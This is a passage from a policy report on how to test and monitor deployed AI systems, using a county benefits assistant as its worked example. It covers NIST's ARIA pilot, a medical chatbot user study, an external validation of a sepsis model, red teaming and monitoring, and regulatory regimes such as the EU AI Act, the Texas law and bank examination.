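|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, trip planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, TV series without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

Figures in the table can be compared only within a row. NIST rules out comparisons between the applications because each is a different product doing a different task, so the table does not show that the meal planner is twice as risky as the trip planner.

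Within each row, scores on the fixed prompts predicted field scores poorly. The trip planner's field score was more than three times its fixed-prompt score, while the meal planner's was less than half. A developer who relied on the fixed prompts would have been too optimistic about the trip planner and too pessimistic about the meal planner. Adding a safety margin to every fixed-prompt score would help with the trip planner but make the error worse for the meal planner.

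Each application's highest score came from a different kind of test. If NIST had left out field testing, the TV application's overall score would have fallen from 4.29 to 3.55, and the other two would have stayed the same. Using the highest result as the overall score is cautious because a good result in one test cannot hide a bad one in another, but it also lets one unreliable test determine the score. Greenberg and colleagues warn that the meal planner's high scores on fixed prompts came from small samples. Averaging its three results would have given 4.16 instead of 6.30.

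The scores for fixed prompts and field testing are also not quite comparable, because the field scores include users' opinions and some annotation questions that NIST did not apply to the fixed prompts. But the annotators answered five questions about both, and NIST published those scores separately. The average of those five still rises for the trip planner, from 0.72 on fixed prompts to 2.13 in field testing, and still falls for the meal planner, from 6.30 to 2.84.

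Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the meal planner's results. Users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, the model may handle isolated scripted prompts badly, or the prompts may not resemble the way people plan meals. The first explanation is less likely because, on the five shared questions, annotators also gave the application much better marks when they read its conversations with field testers. The published scores don't distinguish between the other two.

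The index needs more work. In field testing, annotators gave all three applications scores between 7.41 and 7.42 for superfluous information. Three different products are unlikely to be that similar, so the scores may reflect the scoring method more than the products. NIST has not yet found a way to include measurement uncertainty in the index. The pilot is good evidence that the type of test can change the result, but it cannot show how large the difference usually is.

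NIST's field test also didn't measure harm. Testers told NIST whether they expected to cook the recommended meal, but NIST didn't check what they ate.

### Medical advice from a model and from people using it

A much larger experiment shows how a good model can produce poor results when people use it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine having the symptoms described in a written scenario. Participants had to choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

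Bean and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine or a trusted website. Each group supplied 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| How often a relevant condition appeared | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
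|---|---|---|---|
| In the model's answer, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| In the model's conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

The table shows failures at two points. Average success was about 26 percentage points lower when the model talked to a participant than when it worked alone. Many participants left out information that the model needed. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description of the symptoms, and only seven of those participants added more symptoms later.

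Success fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants were not good at picking the correct ones. Part of the drop comes from the scoring. An answer needed only one correct condition to count as a success, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, so someone who copied down every suggestion would have scored better without understanding more.

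The models also made mistakes of their own. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than the participants who used a model. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action. The models alone chose the correct course of action in 56.3 per cent of cases, and no group using them exceeded 44.2 per cent. A developer who had seen only the models' own results would reasonably have expected the models to help.

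Tests without human participants did not predict the problem either. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases a model scored above 80 per cent on these questions while the people using it scored below 20 per cent on the matching scenario. The researchers then replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient, as a vendor might to avoid the cost of recruiting people. The simulated patients did better than the human participants and behaved too uniformly. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right course of action either every time or never.

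Simulated patients' results in choosing a course of action were only weakly related to those of real participants. When simulated patients did ten percentage points better on a scenario, real participants did only about two to three points better, and for two of the models the margin of error was wide enough that there may have been no relationship. For naming conditions, simulated and real results were not related for any model. A county could therefore not rely on simulated applicants to find out which questions would confuse real ones.

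The experiment has limits. The participants were not ill, and worry might have made them more or less careful. The scenarios covered common conditions. The researchers used programming interfaces and their own chat window, so they did not test any company's finished product, and the August audit's complaint about benchmarks applies here too. A product designed to interview patients could do better, and Bean and colleagues suggest that models will need the skills doctors use to draw out key information.

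The benefits assistant's model could answer 97 per cent of the vendor's questions correctly and still fail applicants who don't know which facts about their wages matter. The county would find this out only if it let applicants describe their own situation and then checked what they believed afterwards.

### A sepsis model in a new hospital

Results can also change for models that don't rely on users typing questions. The American electronic health records company Epic supplied hospitals with a model that uses data already in a patient's record to estimate their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

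Epic had reported an area under the curve (AUC) of between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it, so random guessing would get 0.5. In Michigan, the model's AUC was 0.63. At the alert level the researchers examined, it flagged 6,971 hospital stays, about one in eight of which involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 (67 per cent) of the 2,552 stays in which patients developed sepsis.

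Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and was advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data first. Both responses imply that a hospital cannot simply adopt the developer's accuracy figure.

This is the portability error that sociotechnical critics describe, but it also supports NIST's approach. A hospital that followed MEASURE 2.3 would have tested the model on its own past records before relying on it, without putting any patient at risk. Even if the model's predictions matched those records well, the test would not show that nurses respond to the alerts in time. With seven false alarms for every correct one, nurses might well start to ignore the alerts.

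### What red teaming finds that field testing misses

A field test is bad at finding rare failures. If 19 people try an application and none has a problem, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 15 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A tester would need about 3,000 conversations, as many as the county expects in a month, to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 conversations. Red teamers look for such failures deliberately, so they can find one in an afternoon.

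They also find failures that no ordinary user would cause. Most applicants won't try to trick the assistant into revealing another family's income, so even a large field test might not include an attempt. In a questionnaire, NIST asked red teamers how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked and how much effort was needed. The answers indicate how well a safeguard would resist a determined attacker, but not how many such attackers there are.

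The choice of red teamers affects what they find. People who live with a stereotype, for example, can recognise it in an answer that an American engineer would accept. Kennedy and colleagues cite the criticism that teams inside AI companies may be too uniform and may favour the company's own definitions of harm. In late 2024 Humane Intelligence, which also ran the exercise at CAMLIS, worked with Singapore's IMDA on a challenge to find cultural bias across nine countries and languages.

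Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, studied red-teaming through 26 interviews and by observing three public events. They found that in most exercises, organisers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to a system, invite them to provoke bad behaviour, and use the results to fix the system and test later models. They consider this useful but narrow, because most AI red teams only write prompts, while red teams in the military and in cybersecurity also look for weaknesses in an organisation and its routines.

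A red team of the older kind could have found the county's callback problem by having a member pose as an applicant who works during the day, ask for a callback and see what happened. A red team that only typed into the chat window would have recorded a success when the assistant offered the callback. Singh and colleagues also point out that the public usually gets to test a system only after a company has built it, and so has no say in whether it should exist or what it should do.

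Field testing can reveal problems that red teaming misses. ARIA's TV application scored worse with ordinary users in field tests than with red teamers because the users found it unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying. The red teamers were trying to break its rules and had little reason to care whether it was useful.

The same field test shows why an evaluator should not rely on users' reports alone. The typical tester reported no spoilers, for a risk score of 0.0 on that question, while annotators who read the conversations gave rule violations a score of 3.26. One possible reason is that NIST counted it as a violation when the application withheld information it was allowed to give. A user can see a spoiler but may not notice missing information. An applicant in the county's lobby could likewise leave satisfied without learning about a second programme that would have helped.

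### Applying the results to newer models

The medical experiment used models from 2024, and far more capable ones have since replaced them, so its percentages should not be applied to current products. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether real users will benefit or whether the gap between benchmark scores and users' results will just grow. ARIA's scores have the same problem, since they describe particular applications that NIST tested once.

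The experiment's explanations may still apply after its figures are out of date. A better model could get much of the information participants left out by asking about missing symptoms. It could also give one clear recommendation instead of two or three possibilities. But greater medical knowledge would not necessarily bring either improvement, since the older models already had plenty of it. Researchers could find out by repeating the experiment with the same scenarios and a current model.

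The direction of the error matters as much as its size, and it affects the three positions differently. In the medical experiment, testing the model alone overstated what people could achieve with it. That error makes a benefits assistant or a medical chatbot look better than it is. For a dangerous ability, the same error leads to caution. If a novice with a model does worse than the model alone, a developer that adds safeguards when the model alone crosses a threshold will tend to add them early. This is a good reason to trust capability tests more for weapons risks than for benefits assistants or medical chatbots.

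An important exception to this argument is that a skilled attacker may get more out of a model than its developer did, by combining it with other tools or finding a prompt that the testers never tried. Scripted tests can also find too few problems, as with ARIA's trip planner, which looked almost free of them under fixed prompts. Developers therefore need red teamers and trials with people of different skill levels, even for the risks they can best manage before release.

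*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) recommends learning from industries such as aerospace and pharmaceuticals, where evaluators keep refining measures that apply to real-world performance. The county could do this on a small scale by running its fixed questions and a short trial with applicants each time the vendor changed the underlying model, and recording both results. If the results rose and fell together over several changes, the county could rely more on the questions and hold fewer trials. If they didn't, a high score on the questions would be a poor reason to switch models.

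Some effects will still appear only after release. A lobby trial lasting a few minutes can't show whether applicants come to rely on the assistant over a year, or whether the county cuts its telephone staff because the queue is shorter. Weidinger and colleagues accept that an evaluator may not know a system's direct effects on society until people are using it, and suggest forecasts and comparisons with similar technologies in the meantime. To find out what those effects are, someone has to keep observing how the assistant is used once it is on the website.

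## Whether organisations assess systems in use, with and without legal duties

Monitoring an AI assistant after launch takes staff time, and a county can skip it under NIST's voluntary framework. A legal duty might lead more counties to do it, or might only produce more paperwork. Researchers have less evidence about these effects than about how well tests predict results in use.

### NIST's promise to evaluate its own framework

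In *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023), a short chapter of its AI risk management framework, NIST promised future evaluations of whether the framework works, including ways to measure "bottom-line improvements" in how trustworthy AI systems are. It also intended to develop metrics with outside partners and share the results broadly.

As of early December 2026, NIST appears to have published no evaluation of how the 2023 version of its framework has performed. When NIST (2026) briefed its advisory committee in March, it listed the revised framework as forthcoming but did not list such a study. Once organisations adopt the new wording, it will be harder to measure what the old wording, including the lines that NIST deletes, achieved.

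The 2023 chapter also lists nine benefits that users of the framework can expect, including explicit go/no-go decisions, better information sharing and greater knowledge of context. All nine describe the organisation rather than a fall in the number of people harmed, so a county could gain every one of them and still lose as many eligible applicants as before.

Measuring the effect on people would be difficult even with more money. Lane (2026), in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, written under an agreement with NIST, finds no formal or shared method for measuring how developing AI standards affects innovation and trust. She writes about documents from standards bodies such as ISO and IEC, not NIST's framework, but the problems are much the same. An evaluator has to estimate what would have happened without the standard, for example by comparing similar organisations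 that use a different one. Counting publications and meetings can't replace that estimate. Lane accepts that there may be too few cases, or too much else changing at once, for a full evaluation.

To test the effect of adopting NIST's framework, a state could take twenty counties with similar assistants, pick ten at random to adopt the framework this year, make the other ten wait, and compare the share of eligible households that complete an application. If that share normally varies between counties with a standard deviation of five percentage points, the two groups would have to differ by about 4.4 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Losing one household in every 300 conversations would be a much smaller effect. In a county with 3,000 conversations and 1,000 eligible households a month, that is ten households, or one percentage point.

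The state would do better to compare each county with its own previous year. If the yearly change in a county's share usually has a standard deviation of only one point, a difference of 0.9 points between the groups would be large enough to detect. The trial might then just detect a framework that prevented all of the harm, but it would probably miss one that prevented half.

### What companies reported, and how to score them

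The older evidence on practice is discouraging. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) cites research on large companies in 2022, in which 76 per cent reported making commitments on AI ethics, employing staff for it or publishing their thinking about it. Only 9 per cent reported documenting their data and models, and 2 per cent reported keeping an incident log. The paper also cites a McKinsey survey in which the share of companies working to reduce bias rose from 13 per cent in 2019 to 17 per cent in 2022.

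These figures predate NIST's framework, so they are at best a baseline for judging it. They also depend on what companies chose to report. A company may keep an incident log without disclosing it, although companies usually have a reason to disclose practices that reflect well on them.

Dotan and colleagues developed a maturity model, which describes stages of progress in an organisation's abilities, so that companies could assess how far they had got. It turns NIST's subcategories into 60 statements, such as "We regularly evaluate and document bias and fairness issues related to our AI systems". The evaluator scores each statement and notes the evidence for it. The statements start with "we" to show that the company is responsible, and they describe actions someone could verify, which rules out statements like "Our AI systems are fair".

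An evaluator short of time can score nine broader topics instead of individual statements, but the score for each topic must rise with the number of its statements the company satisfies. The county could not get full marks for measuring risk if it tested security but ignored Spanish-speaking applicants. The evaluator can also score each AI system separately and combine the results. Statements about stages a system hasn't reached can be left out, so that a vendor still designing its assistant would not lose marks for having no monitoring plan.

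Earlier maturity models, several of them from technology companies, used the same order of improvement for every organisation, and some put written policy before practice. A start-up told the researchers that it already had working procedures but no company-wide policy, and feared this would earn it a low score. The new model allows organisations to start with either policy or practice.

Dotan and colleagues warn that selective adoption of good practice can become "a misleading veneer of trustworthy processes" that makes harmful work look legitimate. Their own model doesn't remove this danger, because a company can score itself and a high score shows activity rather than results. At publication, they had tried the model only with a convenience sample of start-up leaders, investors and ethics experts, including members of the NIST team behind the framework, and had left case studies for future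 work.

### An audit duty in New York City

Good independent figures on voluntary practice in later years are scarce. There is better evidence on assessments required by law, from New York City's Local Law 144 on hiring software. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor compare the tool's results by sex and by race or ethnicity. The employer must also publish a summary and notify candidates.

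Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for these documents from 391 employers, and reported in 2024 that they had found 13 notices and 18 audit reports, fewer than one report for every twenty employers. But the law covers only tools that largely replace or substantially assist human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. When a report is missing, an outsider can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt, or is breaking the law.

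New York State's comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The agency had relied mainly on complaints, a poor way to find such problems because rejected candidates seldom know that software was involved.

Neither study used a random sample of employers, and both concern one city and one type of tool. The required audit compares outcomes between groups but doesn't establish whether recruiters follow the tool's scores. This omission is the framing error that Selbst and colleagues described. The New York evidence suggests that a duty has little visible effect when organisations can decide that it doesn't apply to them and nobody checks. It is weaker evidence about duties with a clear scope and an active inspector.

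### Six kinds of monitoring

NIST has published one substantial report on what organisations find difficult after launching an AI system. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-4) divides monitoring into six kinds. The right-hand column applies this scheme to the county.

| Kind of monitoring | What it measures | A question for the county |
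|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Does the assistant still offer a callback for seasonal earnings after a model update? |
| Operational | Whether its infrastructure gives consistent service | Does the chat window load at ten at night? |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Do applicants understand a cautious answer? |
| Security | Where it is open to attack and misuse | Can a stranger extract another family's income? |
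| Compliance | Whether it follows laws, standards and guidelines | Do the stored conversations meet privacy law? |
| Large-scale impacts | Properties with wide effects further on | Do fewer eligible households apply? |

The six kinds come from 87 papers and three online workshops in April and May 2025. The workshops brought together 33 federal specialists, 26 from outside government and 157 members of NIST's AI Consortium. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements and excerpts from the papers by theme.

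NIST's workshops and literature review show what specialists worry about, but not how many organisations monitor their systems or how well, and NIST doesn't present this work as a survey. Nobody recorded the workshops, so the quotations come from notes and chat logs. The review covered only papers released by June 2025, so it missed most of the experience organisations have since gained with agents.

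Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and had the longest list of difficulties. Rao and colleagues suggest this could mean researchers have neglected the subject. That fits the shortage of user testing before release, though the share of comments also depends on who attended.

### Why effects on people are hard to monitor

Some obstacles affect all six kinds. Participants wanted trusted guidelines and often didn't know what to measure, or what to do when a measurement looked wrong. Developers and deployers each hold only part of the information, and privacy law or commercial secrecy may prevent them from sharing it. Vendors add features faster than their customers can check them. Monitoring also competes for funding, and one participant said suppliers have no reason to build it until customers want it.

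The simplest way to assess human factors is to ask users, but participants expected most people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. The farm worker wouldn't be unhappy yet, because the assistant ends the chat by promising a callback, and any reason to complain would arise only after the chat window had closed.

Usage records don't fill this gap, because they show what a person typed but not what the person wanted or understood. The operator also may not know whether that person is a child, a doctor or someone caring for an elderly parent. The county could learn more by linking each conversation to a case file, but it would then be recording what people asked before they had applied for anything, and some would reasonably stop asking.

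A related difficulty is the shortage of correct answers to check the assistant's answers against, which Rao and colleagues list under functionality. The county learns whether a household was eligible by processing its application, but the households it most needs to know about never apply. A monthly accuracy figure based on completed applications would therefore omit the cases where the assistant did the most damage.

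The county could telephone 50 people a month, chosen at random from those who used the chat and left a number, and ask what they had understood and whether they had applied. If one conversation in 300 led an eligible household to give up, the calls would have about a 15 per cent chance of reaching such a household in a month, and about an 87 per cent chance over a year. This is slow but affordable for a small office. It would still miss people who left no number, and the caller would have to try in the evening.

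Large-scale impacts are even harder to assess. Participants asked how to define an impact and how to tell whether some groups suffer more than others. Incident logs suit distinct events but work badly when thousands of people each bear a small part of the harm. For models with published weights, there may also be no central organisation able to see how people use them.

Rao and colleagues' definition of monitoring also excludes much of the evidence a state would need about large-scale impacts, although these are one of the six kinds. To keep the subject manageable, they limit monitoring to an AI system and the components that interact with it directly, and leave out indicators of society and broader economic trends. A comparison of application rates in twenty counties would be such an indicator.

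They also leave open who should do the monitoring. Participants raised that question several times, along with who should put things right when monitoring reveals a problem and how to avoid placing the burden on users.

### Incidents

In its November report, IR 8621, NIST counts both cyberattacks on AI systems and harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions as incidents, but leaves the division of duties for later work.

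Some of that work has a narrower aim than the definition suggests. NIST's workshop slides, *AI Incident Management*, describe two initial projects. One updates the practices for responding to cyberattacks on AI. The other will produce recommendations on misuse and malfunction, emphasising harm to national security and public safety. A model update that made twenty benefits assistants misstate the income limits would be a malfunction, though perhaps not one that NIST would prioritise. The missed callback might not count as a malfunction at all, because the assistant did what the county told it to do.

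NIST's guidance therefore doesn't yet specify whom a deployer should tell, how quickly, or who then has to act. European law covers some of this.

### What the EU's AI Act requires, and when

As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act divides the work on high-risk systems between the provider and the deployer. Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, under both the intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must also consider the training it can expect deployers to have and the context in which it presumes they will use the system. The vendor would do this once for all its customers, so it would document the context of a typical benefits office rather than this one.

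Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, and monitor the system in operation. A deployer with reason to think the system presents a risk must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider first. These duties are much more definite than a statement that responsibility is shared. But deployers monitor on the basis of the provider's instructions, and instructions that describe only error messages and response times won't lead anyone to telephone applicants.

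Article 27 comes closest to requiring an assessment of deployment context. Before first use, public bodies and some private deployers, including those that provide public services, must assess the effects on fundamental rights. They describe the process in which they will use the system, for how long and how often, who is likely to be affected in that specific setting, and what harm those people could suffer. They also describe how people will oversee the system and what they will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. Deployers send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, but don't have to wait for approval.

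A European version of the county might fall outside all three articles. The Act lists as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. An assistant that only answers questions about programmes and paperwork arguably does neither. The upgraded version, which can close an incomplete application, is much more likely to count as high-risk, but in the example the farm worker's family lost its support through the simpler version.

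The providers of most systems on this list also check their own compliance before sale, without an outside body. National authorities can investigate and impose penalties afterwards, but enforcement depends a good deal on how many inspectors they have and how they choose their cases. New York's experience shows that such enforcement can fall short.

None of these duties applies yet. An amending law moved the date for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The new date covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains, and those sections include Articles 9, 26 and 27. For high-risk AI built into products such as machinery, the date is 2 August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, before the original deadline.

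EU lawmakers delayed the requirements so that companies would first have the necessary standards and guidelines, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. This reason is sound, since the European draft on risk management was still out for consultation that summer. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticises the changes as more cosmetic than real because they mostly buy time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems.

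The same amendment added bans, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. These rules about what a system produces took effect a year before the duties to examine the setting in which it is used. A ban on certain images is quicker to write and easier to enforce because it doesn't have to describe that setting.

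### Legal protection for following NIST's framework

Some American states have tried rewarding companies that follow a risk management framework. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in effect since 1 January 2026, gives a defence to a company that discovers a violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. The state attorney general enforces the law and must give the company 60 days to fix the violation before taking action.

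This provision does not require anyone in Texas to examine deployment context. A company does so if it wants the defence, and the attorney general would review the quality of the work only after a dispute had begun. The incentive is also limited because the main prohibitions concern intent, such as deploying AI to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage self-harm. The county never intended to deter the farm worker, so it would have little need for the defence.

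A company that followed only NIST's generative AI profile might claim the Texas law's defence without having done much about human oversight or the decision whether to proceed, because the profile has gaps in both areas. The law refers to the profile's most recent version, so if NIST shortened the profile, companies could get the same protection for less work.

Colorado's original AI law was more demanding. It required deployers of high-risk systems to run a risk management programme and complete impact assessments. It also offered a legal defence to those who found and corrected a violation while following NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. The state repealed and replaced the law in 2026, before anyone could study whether combining these requirements with a legal defence worked.

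### Bank examiners

American banks face pressure from government examiners, who visit regularly and can read their files. In 2026, the federal regulator of national banks gave its examiners a framework that applies mainly to generative systems and agents. Its sixteen components range from a system's defined purpose to reporting.

Examiners can expect stronger controls where a failure would do more damage. They classify a system by its possible consequences, how much authority the bank has given it, and how closely people supervise it, more than by how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may therefore deserve more attention than a sophisticated model that drafts internal memos. This test would separate the county's assistant that answers questions from the one that closes files, much as the European list does.

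The bank has to examine its own setting. Its internal auditors check that work, and examiners may challenge both the work and the audit. But the framework is guidance for examiners and offers illustrative considerations, not fixed requirements. The regulator doesn't require banks to treat AI as a separate risk or set a separate tolerance for it. An examiner who finds a weakness would rely on the bank's existing duties in areas such as lending, operations and consumer protection.

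| Arrangement | Who examines the setting | Who checks | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Provider, for typical use; deployer, for its own use; public bodies and some others, for effects on rights | Usually the provider itself before sale; national authorities afterwards | Adopted; applies to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 |
| Texas defence | A company that wants the protection | The attorney general, once there is a case | In effect since January 2026 |
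| US bank examination | The bank | Internal auditors, then government examiners | In use as guidance |

Of the three arrangements, the one for banks has the weakest wording on what an organisation must do, but its checks are probably the strongest because an examiner can return and ask what the bank did about last year's finding. It would be expensive to copy because it depends on permanent examiners and a limited number of banks that already keep detailed records. No comparable official visits county benefits offices to ask how their software treats applicants. There is no published evidence yet that examinations under this framework have reduced harm to customers.

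### A licence for one system in one setting

In *AI Deployment Authorisation*, Saparning (2026) argues that none of NIST's framework, ISO standards, audits or the EU's AI Act settles whether a particular system may operate in a particular place for a particular purpose. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate applies to the organisation, and the White House accord applies to the companies that build the models. He wants a regulator to certify the deployment itself, with a certificate that insurers and purchasers could check by computer.

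Saparning describes a deployment by its model, data, permitted actions, human oversight, technical controls and intended use. An assessor gives the deployment five scores from 0 to 100, for risk, alignment with human goals and rules, effects on third parties, control, and ease of auditing. The regulator sets a threshold for each jurisdiction and field. Normally every score has to reach the threshold, so a good result in one area can't make up for a bad one in another. Where safety is critical, the lower end of each score's margin of error has to reach it as well.

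Suppose the county's assistant scores 84 for risk, 88 for alignment, 71 for effects on third parties, 90 for control and 93 for auditability, and the threshold for each score is 75. The average is 85.2, but the regulator refuses permission because the score for effects on third parties is below the threshold. It could also approve the assistant on conditions, such as more frequent reviews, or withdraw the certificate later if there were a serious incident.

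The proposal has an error in its definitions. Saparning defines the risk score as the expected probability and severity of harm, and the third score as the size of the effects on others. Under a literal reading of these definitions, a more dangerous system would score higher and pass more easily. The rule works only if the assessor reverses both scales.

That is easy to correct, but finding a basis for the 71 is much harder. Saparning relies on standardised tests and verifiable evidence, and proposes cryptographic records to stop anyone altering the evidence later. These records can show that a file is unchanged, but they can't show whether the right people were in the test. Rao and colleagues found no settled measures of beneficial effects on people, and scores from tests without users have poorly predicted what users achieve. A regulator that refused permission at 71 and granted it at 76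 would be claiming more precision than the evidence allows.

An organisation can follow NIST's framework without getting an independent decision, because it makes the go/no-go decision about its own product or service. A licensing body could refuse a county that had set its limit at ten deterred households a month, but none of the three existing arrangements would reliably do so before launch.

Aviation and banking combine permission with continuing risk management. American airlines must run safety management systems in which they identify hazards and control risks, and bank examiners spend much of their time on how banks manage credit. The comparison with these industries therefore supports Saparning's argument less than it appears to. He writes that aviation regulators issue certificates instead of asking airlines to map risk, and that financial regulators impose capital requirements instead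 of asking banks to manage credit exposure. The Boeing 737 MAX was also certified before its two crashes, so the reliability of a licence depends on what the applicant tells the regulator.

Supporters of voluntary frameworks can reply that licensing would be slow and would suit small organisations badly. If the underlying language model changed four times a year and the eligibility document once, twenty counties would have 100 altered deployments a year, and each could need a new decision under Saparning's definition. A three-month wait for a licence would also mean about 270 more abandoned calls, because about 90 seasonal workers a month give up on the telephone queue. A county that could choose its own tests might spend the money licensing would require on evening callbacks instead.

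This reply is strong for an assistant that answers general questions. A licensing officer with the county's file would have seen a sensible scope, two trials with applicants and a plan for callbacks, and would probably have approved it. The officer would have discovered the missed calls in the orchard only by asking when caseworkers telephone, a question a caseworker could have asked at no cost.

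The reply is weaker for the upgrade that lets the system close applications. A tester can examine the upgraded system's few permitted actions one by one, and a mistake can harm a family even if no one misreads an answer. A state could require prior permission for that upgrade alone. For the ordinary assistant, it could require each county to telephone a sample of applicants and send the results to a state agency. The agency would then have figures from all twenty counties and could visit those where applicants most often gave up.
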